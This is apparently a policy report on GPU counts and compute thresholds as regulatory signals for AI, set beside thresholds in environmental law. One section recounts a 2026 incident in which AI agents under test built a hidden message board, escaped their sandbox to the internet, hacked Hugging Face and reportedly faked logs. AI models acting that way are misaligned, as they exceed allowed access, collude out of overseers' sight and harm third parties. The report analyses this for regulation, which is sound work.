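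A regulator can reduce these risks by asking only for what it needs to find large users, which is names, chip types and chip-hours, but not code, training data or model parameters. For owners of the very largest sites, a confidential report would reveal little about capacity that Epoch doesn't already publish. A medium-sized developer whose cluster nobody has noticed would lose more secrecy, but a regulator most needs reports from developers like that. Finding out what the chips are doing as well would be more intrusive. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier intended to identify training while protecting the privacy of law-abiding operators, but Ansari argues that no system can offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

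Nvidia's public objection to the Chip Security Act is about control. The company wants its chips to have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids all three. But the sentence it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. Still, a location check doesn't need a kill switch, and Transformer reports that it would not expose the data a chip is processing.

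Critics also doubt that tracking would work well enough to be worthwhile. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. CSET's findings partly support this, since its researchers expect tracking to produce leads rather than proof. They recommend letting companies try different methods before BIS requires any, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

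Most advanced AI chips come from American designers, so other countries also worry that a system letting Washington disable chips remotely would give it power over their data centers. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering cannot solve. A registry that could not shut chips down would be easier for those countries to accept, though it would still give whoever ran it a list of their most valuable computing sites.

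## How much warning does a GPU count give?

A regulator who knew where every large cluster was would get several months' notice of the first model trained on a new one. The regulator would get much less warning of later models, because the chips would already be there and the count wouldn't change when another training run began. A training threshold applies to every model, but a developer with one of today's largest clusters can cross it within hours or days of starting. A regulator can't learn from either measure what the model will be able to do. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that incident is a good case for judging how useful each kind of signal would have been.

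### From chip order to release

A developer that needs a new cluster orders the chips and builds a site for them. It then trains a model on the cluster, tests it, starts using it internally and releases it. These stages overlap, since developers test unfinished models and employees may use a model before the tests are complete.

Public information about how long each stage takes is patchy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days in 2024, which was unusually fast. Training runs for leading models normally take two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. Developers make some models only for research and never release them.

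The table shows an invented schedule based loosely on those figures. The developer orders 100,000 H100s, takes four months to build the site, trains a model for three months and tests it for two.

| Signal | When it arrives | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its chip order | Start of the project | 9 months |
| Developer declares its training plan | Just before training | 5 months |
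| Model passes 10^25 FLOP | Day 3 of training | Just under 5 months |
| Model passes 10^26 FLOP | Day 29 of training | About 4 months |
| Developer tests the finished model | After training | 2 months or less |

The chip order gives by far the earliest signal, but only once per cluster. If a developer trains a second model on the same cluster, or rents one that someone else has already built, the regulator gets every signal in the table except the first.

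Regulators may also need warning before a developer uses the model internally, not just before release. If employees start using the model the day training ends, the declared plan gives three months' warning instead of five, and tests of the finished model give none.

### How quickly a cluster reaches a threshold

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the time a cluster needs to reach a training threshold:

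t = C ÷ (N × H × U)

C is the threshold in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each and U the utilization. For 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP,

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The table gives the times for other clusters on the same assumptions.

| Cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
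| 758 H100s (the US limit on remote access for Chinese companies) | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 3,250 H100s | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 H100s (about the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find) | 29 days | 293 days |
| 32,500 H100s | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 H100s (about the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order) | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,112,000 H100-equivalents (Colossus 2) | 6 hours | 2.6 days |

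A developer is unlikely to use all of Colossus 2 for one training run, but even a tenth of it would pass the European threshold in under three days.

At these speeds, regulators would get very little notice from a rule that applied only once a model crossed the threshold. If the AI Act's two-week notice period always began at the crossing, a developer with 100,000 H100s could cross the threshold on day 3 and notify the European Commission on day 17. A developer using all of Colossus 2 could notify the Commission 11 days after finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP. Under the Act, however, the period also begins when a developer learns that its model will cross the threshold, which is normally before training.

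An alert partway to the threshold has the same weakness. If cloud companies warned the regulator when a customer had used half of 10^25 FLOP, a customer with 100,000 H100s would trigger the warning after a day and a half. The regulator would have a day and a half left before the model reached the threshold.

Once a run crosses the threshold, the time left before it ends depends on how far past the threshold it goes. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s reaches about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it passes the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP with 61 days to go. A run on the same cluster that stops at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP passes it three days before the end. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 never crossed it.

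Any early warning therefore has to come from the cluster or from the developer's declared plan. The plan is more informative because it concerns a particular model, but the developer can change it. On 100,000 H100s, each day of training adds 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer that had planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could pass 10^26 by training for three more days. A regulator relying on plans would need to hear about changes within a day or two, while a cluster of that size takes months to build and is hard to hide.

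### What a count leaves open

Developers can switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model without buying more chips, so even a perfect register of GPUs wouldn't show that a training run had begun. It also wouldn't show when during training the model might become able to do something dangerous.

Most alarms based on cluster size would be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 500 clusters, each large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. In a given quarter, 20 of them are training frontier models, and the other 480 are serving customers, training smaller models or doing scientific work. If the regulator treats every cluster of that size as a possible frontier training run, it will raise 24 false alarms for every true one.

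Suppose the regulator then adds a second check, perhaps by analyzing power use or questioning cloud companies. The check detects 90% of the frontier runs and wrongly flags 10% of the other clusters:

- True alarms: 0.9 × 20 = 18
- False alarms: 0.1 × 480 = 48

Only 27% of the alarms are now true, even though the check is right about nine clusters in ten. Ordinary clusters so outnumber frontier ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. If the check wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary clusters, there would be about five false alarms, and 79% of the alarms would be true. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues' power-meter method had a false-alarm rate that low, but it was distinguishing training from other work, which is a different problem from telling a frontier model from a smaller one.

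A true alarm in this example means only that someone is training a frontier model. Perhaps one of the 20 models will have a dangerous new ability.

The harm from so many false alarms depends on how the regulator responds to them. Sending 480 unnecessary forms each quarter would be a nuisance. If every alarm led to a week-long visit by five inspectors, checking all 500 clusters would take about 190 full-time inspectors. If the regulator used the second check at its original error rate, 25 inspectors could make the 66 visits, but the regulator would miss two of the frontier runs.

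### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most important one, Internal Model 1, as comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran many copies of its models as agents, which take actions on a computer to complete a task. It kept them in isolated virtual computers and intended most of them to work alone, without internet access.

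The agents could all reach one shared service, which they used to install software. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and the service gradually became a message board. On May 26 an agent tricked the service into connecting to the internet. In late May an internal OpenAI team noticed the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access. But the staff who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't realize how significant these findings were. They rebuilt the service and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the message board and regained internet access.

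In one of these tests, ExploitGym, agents must break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents got stuck on them and looked for solutions elsewhere.

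On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used two previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attackers took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

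Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after the break-in, and the company connected the two events the next day. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed by then. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

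### Why SB 53 did not cover it

Jonathan Snow, an official at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Possible reasons are the law's definition of an incident, OpenAI not having released the main model, and the compute threshold.

The definition is the best-supported explanation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the law. Three require at least a physical injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

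Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met all of them, with the one about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. They wrote in July, before most of the details came out. Mission Local has since reported that, according to an independent investigation by METR, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Both strengthen the argument that OpenAI should have reported the hack, though the state's position is that it had no duty to do so.

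KQED's simpler explanation is that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill.

The gap probably isn't due to the main model being unreleased. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a company reporting an incident to state whether it involved internal use of a model. That requirement would make little sense if the law exempted unreleased models.

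The compute threshold is harder to rule out. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside the rules. This is possible because the deception category applies only to a "frontier model", defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol gives no FLOP figure. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local understood her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she may have meant compute.

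Arnold and Llerena assume that the models were covered and still doubt that OpenAI had to report the hack. So lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 might not have made the hack reportable, even if the threshold was also an obstacle. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so their laws will have the same gap.

The state would also have learned very little from a mandatory report. OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, so the report would have been due in early August, about two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short description. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but European law doesn't require an independent investigation.

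*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose what they find, so that later rules can draw on this evidence. In the law's first big test, the information came from Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators whose access OpenAI controlled. METR and its partner Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

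California has since moved toward stronger rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

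The review that followed came out on November 18. It recommends that companies report more kinds of safety incident and undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposes emergency shutdown powers and baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature took "all" literally, those standards wouldn't depend on a compute threshold. These are recommendations, and SB 53's definition of an incident has not changed.

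### Would a GPU count have helped?

A GPU count would not have predicted the attack. OpenAI was already one of the world's largest users of AI chips, so any register would have included it long before May. Knowing the training compute would not have helped much either, because Internal Model 1 was about the same scale as a model OpenAI had already deployed.

The warning signs were in the models' behavior. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs behind Internal Model 1, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Training rewarded some of this behavior. During the tests, the agents most responsible for the attack used very large amounts of computation to reason about their tasks. The German broadcaster DW quotes OpenAI as saying the models used a "substantial amount" of computing power looking for a way onto the internet.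 This inference ran on chips the company already had, and from outside it would have looked much like any other use of the cluster.

Capability tests have produced a more useful signal. In August, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, Fortune (2026) reports. That warning identified a specific danger before release. But the July attack happened during a test of the same kind of ability, so a regulator can't assume that a model is harmless while it is still being tested.

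A GPU count could still have helped indirectly, by giving the state a list of companies to question about their training and testing. GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. If California had required this within SB 53's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had until mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in, to report the internet access its team noticed in late May. An official might then have asked why agents were using the internet without permission. But OpenAI's own incident team missed the significance in July, and an official reading a short report might have missed it too.

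A chip register would be more useful for finding lesser-known developers than for identifying OpenAI, which California already knew about. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and KQED points out that outsiders don't know how often this happens at developers that don't disclose it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he similarly warned that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

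Even a complete list of large clusters will cover less of this risk as capable models spread. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar hacking abilities soon. Anyone who downloads such a model can skip training and run agents on far fewer chips than either the European or the American threshold implies.

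## How do environmental laws use quantities to stand in for risk?

Environmental regulators have used rough proxies for decades. They can't know in advance how many people a chemical leak will hurt, but they can find out how many tonnes of chlorine a factory stores. Many environmental laws therefore impose duties on a company once it stores, makes or could release more than a set amount, or once it plans a project above a set size. Six laws, three European and three American, show the main designs.

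| Law | What it measures | When the main duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| EU Seveso III Directive | Dangerous substances on a site at one time | Before construction or operation |
| EU REACH regulation | Volume of a chemical made or imported each year | Before production or import |
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Volume of a chemical handled each year | The following year |
| US Clean Air Act | The most pollution a plant could release in a year | Before construction |
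| EU Environmental Impact Assessment Directive | Size of a project | Before planning permission |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act | Whether a chemical is new | At least 90 days before production |

The Toxic Substances Control Act is the odd one out. It covers new chemicals whatever the amount, and quantity matters mainly for exemptions.

### Chemicals stored on a site

In July 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over the surrounding area. Europe's law on industrial accidents is named after the town. The current version, Seveso III, is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). It treats everything under one operator's control at one location as a single site and sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. In 2022 it covered 11,059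 sites, about 43% of them in the upper tier, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

The annex to *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* sets quantities for 48 named substances or groups of substances. For everything else it uses 21 hazard categories, such as flammable gases. These are some of the named ones:

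| Substance | Lower tier begins at (tonnes) | Upper tier begins at (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Gasoline, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The quantities depend on how dangerous each substance is. A site reaches the lower tier with 300 kilograms of phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, or with more than 8,000 times as much gasoline. The quantities also depend on a substance's form, so ammonium nitrate has four separate entries. The lower tier begins at 5,000 tonnes for certain mixed fertilizers, but at 10 tonnes for rejected material and for fertilizer that fails a detonation test.

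Dioxins have only an upper-tier quantity, one kilogram. Because some dioxins are much more toxic than others, the operator multiplies the weight of each by a toxicity factor before adding them up. The total is an equivalent weight of TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso, and is much like a count of H100-equivalents.

The threshold applies to the largest quantity that is on the site, or is likely to be, at any one time. A factory that uses 500 tonnes of chlorine a year but never holds more than eight at once is below the chlorine threshold, while one that holds 12 tonnes for a single week is above it, since the directive has no exemption for short periods. The operator can ignore stocks of up to 2% of the relevant threshold (200 kilograms for chlorine in the lower tier) as long as they are stored where they couldn't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

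An operator might hold several substances, each a little below its own line. To deal with this, the directive expresses each quantity as a fraction of its line and adds the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is the quantity at which the tier begins. If the sum is 1 or more, the site belongs in that tier.

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a line of 10 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of another acutely toxic substance, from a category with a line of 50 tonnes. Neither is enough by itself, but together they give

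6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

The directive therefore covers the site. To find the tier, the operator repeats the calculation with the upper-tier quantities, which are 25 and 200 tonnes:

6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365.

This is well below 1, so the site is in the lower tier.

The operator has to calculate the sum three times, once each for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. A substance with more than one kind of hazard counts toward each relevant sum. Suppose another site holds 3 tonnes of a very toxic substance with a threshold of 5 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of a flammable liquid with a threshold of 50 tonnes. The fractions are again 0.6 and 0.5. But if the toxic substance doesn't burn and the liquid isn't toxic, they belong in different sums. Neither sum reaches 1, so the directive doesn't cover the site.

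The operator of any site above the lower threshold must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authorities that it has done so. The operator must also write a prevention policy and send the authorities a notice listing the substances on the site, their quantities and physical form, the site's activities, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. For a new site, the notice is due a "reasonable period" before construction or operation begins. The operator must also tell the authorities in advance about any significant change in the quantities.

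Upper-tier sites have heavier duties. The operator must produce a safety report that sets out how major accidents could happen and shows that the precautions are adequate. For a new site, the authority must give its conclusions on the report before construction or operation starts. The operator must also draw up an emergency plan for the site and give public authorities the information they need to plan for the surrounding area. People who live nearby must receive safety instructions without having to ask.

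Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority has a program based on its own appraisal of each site's hazards. The authority must prohibit the use of a site if its precautions are seriously deficient, and may do so if the operator has not sent the notice or a required report on time.

The directive makes some allowance for what quantities can't capture about a site. Authorities must identify groups of covered sites close enough together that an accident at one could spread to another, and the operators must then share information. The Commission can also propose legislation to exclude a listed substance if it could not in practice cause a major accident.

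Seveso III remains in force. In its 2025 report, the Commission plans better enforcement and simpler reporting but announces no revision. The EU is rewriting several other environmental laws to cut paperwork. Seveso III is not among the affected laws listed in EEB's *EU lawmakers weaken pollution protections in Omnibus setback* (2026), a December press release from a network of environmental groups that opposes the changes.

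### Chemicals made or imported each year

The stock on a site is a sensible measure for explosions and leaks, but people can also come into contact with a chemical in products, at work or in drinking water. The amount a company puts on the market each year is a better guide to that exposure, and REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, uses this measure. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2015) requires a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The company can't lawfully make, import or sell that much until it registers, but it can normally start within three weeks of submitting a complete registration.

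The amount of information required in the registration increases with tonnage across four bands, each adding to the requirements of the one below. reachonline.eu's *Article 12* lists the bands as they stood in July 2026.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of what the company must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties and simple tests, such as whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria |
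| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study of toxicity and an assessment of how to use the substance safely |
| 100 to 1,000 | Proposals for longer studies, such as a 90-day study of toxicity |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for further long-term studies, which can include cancer studies |

In the two highest bands, the company proposes the most demanding tests and waits for the agency to approve them, which helps avoid unnecessary experiments on animals. When a company's volume reaches the next band, it must immediately tell the agency what additional information it will need.

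Under REACH, how much a company must find out about a chemical depends on the quantity it makes. A company might therefore know less about a harmful substance it makes at five tonnes a year than about a harmless one it makes at 5,000. The rules use quantity anyway because testing is expensive and a larger volume will usually expose more people.

The tonnage is also counted separately for each company. If ten companies each import 0.9 tonnes of the same substance, nine tonnes enter Europe and nobody has to register it.

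REACH relies much less on volume for the most hazardous chemicals, which it calls substances of very high concern. These include chemicals that cause cancer or genetic mutations, chemicals that harm reproduction, and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The agency first puts such a substance on a candidate list. The Commission can then move it to a second list, which sets a date after which nobody may use it or sell it for use without authorization.

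Authorization has no minimum tonnage. Apart from some exemptions, such as scientific research, a company needs it whether it uses 50 kilograms or 50 tonnes. To get it, the company must show that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The agency still considers volume when deciding which candidate substances to deal with first, giving priority to those that companies use in large amounts or in ways that spread them widely.

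REACH again uses a tonnage threshold for substances of very high concern in finished products. A producer or importer generally has to notify the agency if such a substance makes up more than 0.1% of a product's weight and totals more than one tonne a year across those products.

### Chemicals handled each year

The US Toxics Release Inventory also uses yearly volumes, but its purpose is to tell the public about pollution. A facility in a covered industry with the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees must report on any listed chemical it handles above a yearly threshold. The threshold is usually 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) for making or processing a chemical, and 10,000 pounds for using it in other ways, such as cleaning equipment.

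These thresholds depend on how much of the chemical a facility handles, even if very little of it escapes. A facility that exceeds one must report how much it released into the air, water and land, and how it managed the rest of its waste. The report is due by July 1 of the following year, so a facility that exceeds the threshold in January 2026 has until July 2027 to file. Exceeding the threshold doesn't require the facility to release less or ask for permission.

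A line of 25,000 pounds is far too high for some chemicals. Mercury, for example, doesn't break down, and it becomes more concentrated as it moves up the food chain from small organisms to fish and to the people who eat them. In EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999), the Environmental Protection Agency therefore lowered the lines for toxic chemicals that persist and build up in this way. It used two measurements:

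- If half of the chemical is still present in water, soil or sediment after two months, and it can reach 1,000 times the concentration of the surrounding water in fish or other aquatic life, the line is 100 pounds.
- If half is still present after six months, and the concentration can reach 5,000 times that of the water, the line is 10 pounds.

The rule set an even lower threshold for dioxins because facilities produce them in tiny amounts, usually by accident. That threshold is 0.1 gram, roughly a hundred-millionth of the usual 25,000 pounds. FindLaw's *Lower thresholds for chemicals of special concern* gives the same figure in the text of January 2025, along with 10 pounds for mercury compounds and 100 pounds for lead compounds, which EPA added later. CustomsMobile's *Lower thresholds for chemicals of special concern*, a copy of the federal rules as revised in November 2025, still lists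 the lower thresholds.

The difference between a 10-pound and a 25,000-pound threshold matters a great deal for a facility that handles a chemical only as an impurity. A power plant burning coal that contains 0.1 parts per million of mercury handles 10 pounds of mercury for every 50,000 tons of coal, which a large plant can burn in a couple of weeks. It would have to burn 125 million tons to reach 25,000 pounds. When a facility adds up how much of an ordinary chemical it handles, it can also leave out impurities below a certain concentration. EPA removed that exemption for persistent chemicals.

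### What a plant could emit

A regulator approving a plant before construction has no emissions records to use. The US Clean Air Act measures a plant's size by its "potential to emit", the most pollution it could release if it ran at full capacity all year.

In parts of the United States where the air meets federal standards, a company needs a special permit before it starts building a "major" source of pollution. It must use the best available pollution controls and show that the plant won't push the local air over federal limits. As of July 2026, the general threshold in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, was 250 short tons (of 2,000 pounds each) a year of a regulated pollutant. The threshold was 100 tons for 28 listed types of plant, including charcoal factories, oil refineries and large fossil-fuel boilers.

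The thresholds are lower for more dangerous pollutants and in more polluted places. The Code of Federal Regulations sets a separate threshold for major sources of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene, at 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of all of them combined. In the areas with the worst smog, such as Los Angeles, the threshold for pollutants that form ozone is 10 tons a year.

To see how potential to emit works, take a plant with a line of 250 tons that releases 80 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full power. A year has 8,760 hours, so its potential to emit is

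80 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 350 tons.

The owner may expect to run the plant for only 3,000 hours a year and release 120 tons. This plan doesn't affect the calculation, because the owner could change it at any time.

The owner can, however, accept a binding limit. Illinois General Assembly's *Potential to Emit*, a state definition closely based on the federal one, treats pollution controls and restrictions on hours or materials as part of the plant's design, provided that they are enforceable. The limit must be enforceable under federal law, or a state or local agency must be able to enforce it in practice as well as on paper. If the plant's permit allows no more than 6,000 hours a year, its potential to emit falls to

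80 × 6,000 ÷ 2,000 = 240 tons.

The plant is now just below the major-source threshold, and regulators call it a "synthetic minor" source. The owner avoids the major-source permit but gives up the right to run the plant all year. Inspectors can check the limit against the plant's operating logs, which is easier than measuring everything the chimney emits.

Federal rules also cover plants that start below the major-source threshold. If a regulator later relaxes a plant's limit and the plant becomes major for that reason alone, the owner must meet the requirements for a major source as if construction had not yet begun. If such a plant expands, and the expansion would be a major source by itself, the expansion needs a major-source permit.

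The calculation leaves out what the Illinois definition calls secondary emissions. The project causes these emissions, but they come from outside the plant, such as from a separate facility that opens to supply it.

### The size of a project

A new airport or quarry can damage the environment in too many ways for a single pollutant to represent them, so the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive uses the project's physical size, measured differently for each type of project. The current text, EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), has two lists of projects.

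Projects on the first list always need an assessment. Some are there whatever their size, including nuclear power stations and most oil refineries. For others, the list, *Projects referred to in Article 4(1)* (2014), sets a minimum size:

| Project | Assessment always required |
|---|---|
| Power station that burns fuel | Heat output of 300 megawatts or more |
| Airport | Runway of 2,100 meters or more |
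| Quarry or open-cast mine | Site of more than 25 hectares |
| Wastewater treatment plant | Capacity for the waste of more than 150,000 people |
| Intensive pig farm | More than 3,000 places for pigs over 30 kilograms |

Smaller versions of these projects are generally on the second list, along with many other types, such as wind farms and shopping centers. For this list, the authorities in each country decide whether a project needs an assessment, a step known as screening. They can examine each case, set their own thresholds or criteria, or combine the two. A pig farm with 2,900 places may therefore still need an assessment, even though it is under the 3,000 threshold.

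In screening, the developer describes the project and its likely effects, and the authority normally has up to 90 days after receiving this information to decide whether the project needs an assessment. The authority must consider the project's size, its location, and the kind of harm it might do, including harm that builds up with other projects nearby. A ten-hectare quarry beside a protected wetland may need an assessment even if the same quarry on poor farmland doesn't.

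Countries have some freedom to set their own thresholds, but size can't be the only test. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for using thresholds that took no account of a project's location. The court also objected that developers could split a large project into several smaller ones, each below the threshold, and avoid an assessment of the whole.

When a project does need an assessment, the developer must write a report on the project's likely effects, the reasonable alternatives studied, and how the damage will be avoided or reduced. The public and the relevant authorities can then comment before permission is granted. The size threshold guarantees this review for large projects, but the authority that decides on permission only has to take the findings into account and can still approve a project that will harm the environment.

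The directive will probably be the first of the European laws discussed here to change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed faster environmental assessments. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reports that national governments agreed their negotiating position at the end of September 2026. They want a single point of contact for developers, more digital procedures, clearer deadlines and a fixed list of "strategic" projects. The European Parliament adopted its position on November 25 by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. The two sides still have to agree on a final text, so the existing rules continue to apply.

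### Notice before a new chemical

Tonnage is little help with a chemical that nobody has made before, because regulators don't yet know how much of it would be dangerous. The US Toxic Substances Control Act therefore requires a review of new chemicals before production. EPA keeps an inventory of chemicals already in commercial use in the United States and explains that any substance not on it counts as new.

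The section of the law titled *Manufacturing and processing notices*, published by govinfo, requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts to make or import a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical's identity, planned production volume, uses, and how workers and the environment might be exposed to it. The company must also include any test results it has. Unlike REACH, the law doesn't require every company to run a standard set of tests before submitting a notice, so EPA often has to estimate a new chemical's hazards from those of similar ones.

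EPA then has to reach a decision about the risk:

- If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead.
- If it has too little information, or thinks the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, it must issue an order with restrictions. The order can also require testing or prohibit production until the company provides more evidence.
- If it finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban it.

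EPA must also issue an order if a company will produce a chemical in substantial quantities and large amounts could reach people or the environment, even if it has not found that the chemical may be harmful.

If EPA's review runs past the 90 days, the agency generally has to refund the company's fee, but nobody may make the chemical until EPA has reached its decision and taken any action the law requires. A late review therefore delays the product, and EPA can still act after the deadline.

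A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply to EPA for a low-volume exemption, which has a shorter review of 30 days. EPA can refuse the exemption if the chemical might be dangerous even in that amount. Separate exemptions cover research and some polymers.

EPA can also review a chemical that is already on the inventory by declaring a particular use of it a "significant new use", taking into account the expected volume and how the use would change people's exposure. Anyone who wants to make or process the chemical for that use must then give the same 90 days' notice and wait for a decision. Without this rule, a company could win approval for a chemical that stays inside sealed factory equipment and later sell it as a household spray.

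The 90-day rule was still in place in June 2026, when EPA also let companies request priority review of new chemicals for certain data center projects.

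## Do the lessons of environmental thresholds apply to GPUs?

Most of the lessons about designing and enforcing a threshold apply to GPUs. The environmental record is much less help in choosing the number, because developers get more capability from the same GPU every year, while a tonne of chlorine remains equally dangerous.

AI policy writers have tended to look to other fields for comparisons. Ball compared compute thresholds with banking rules, and Cohere contrasted them with thresholds in medicine and aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) drew on consumer products and energy policy. Environmental law has a longer record of how people behave around a threshold, but any parallel with AI has to be inferred from factories and farms because AI companies keep the equivalent data secret.

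### Size and circumstances

In the 1990s, Irish law required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares, for planting new forest only above 70, and for reclaiming land only above 100. The European Commission took Ireland to court (*Commission v Ireland*) because smaller projects could also do serious damage.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) sets out the Commission's examples. A company started extracting peat at Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary in 1994 without an assessment, because the area was under 50 hectares. By the time anyone asked, in 1996, whether the project needed one, it had grown past 50 hectares. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 256 hectares of newly reclaimed land at 59 sites. The sites averaged about four hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold, and none had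 needed an assessment.

The court ruled that a country may use thresholds but may not base them on size alone. Even a small project can do great harm in a sensitive place, and some kinds of project can do irreversible harm whatever their size. For example, planting trees on a living bog destroys the bog.

Ireland argued that the Commission hadn't proved anyone had abused the thresholds. The court replied that the Commission didn't have to, because the fault was in the wording of the law. The directive was meant to prevent damage, so waiting for damage before correcting the law would make little sense. Ireland also objected that assessing every small plot would cost more than the peat was worth, much as Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small AI companies. The court suggested setting several thresholds that vary with the type of project and its location. Countries can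 also combine thresholds with case-by-case checks, according to current guidance from Ireland's Department of Housing.

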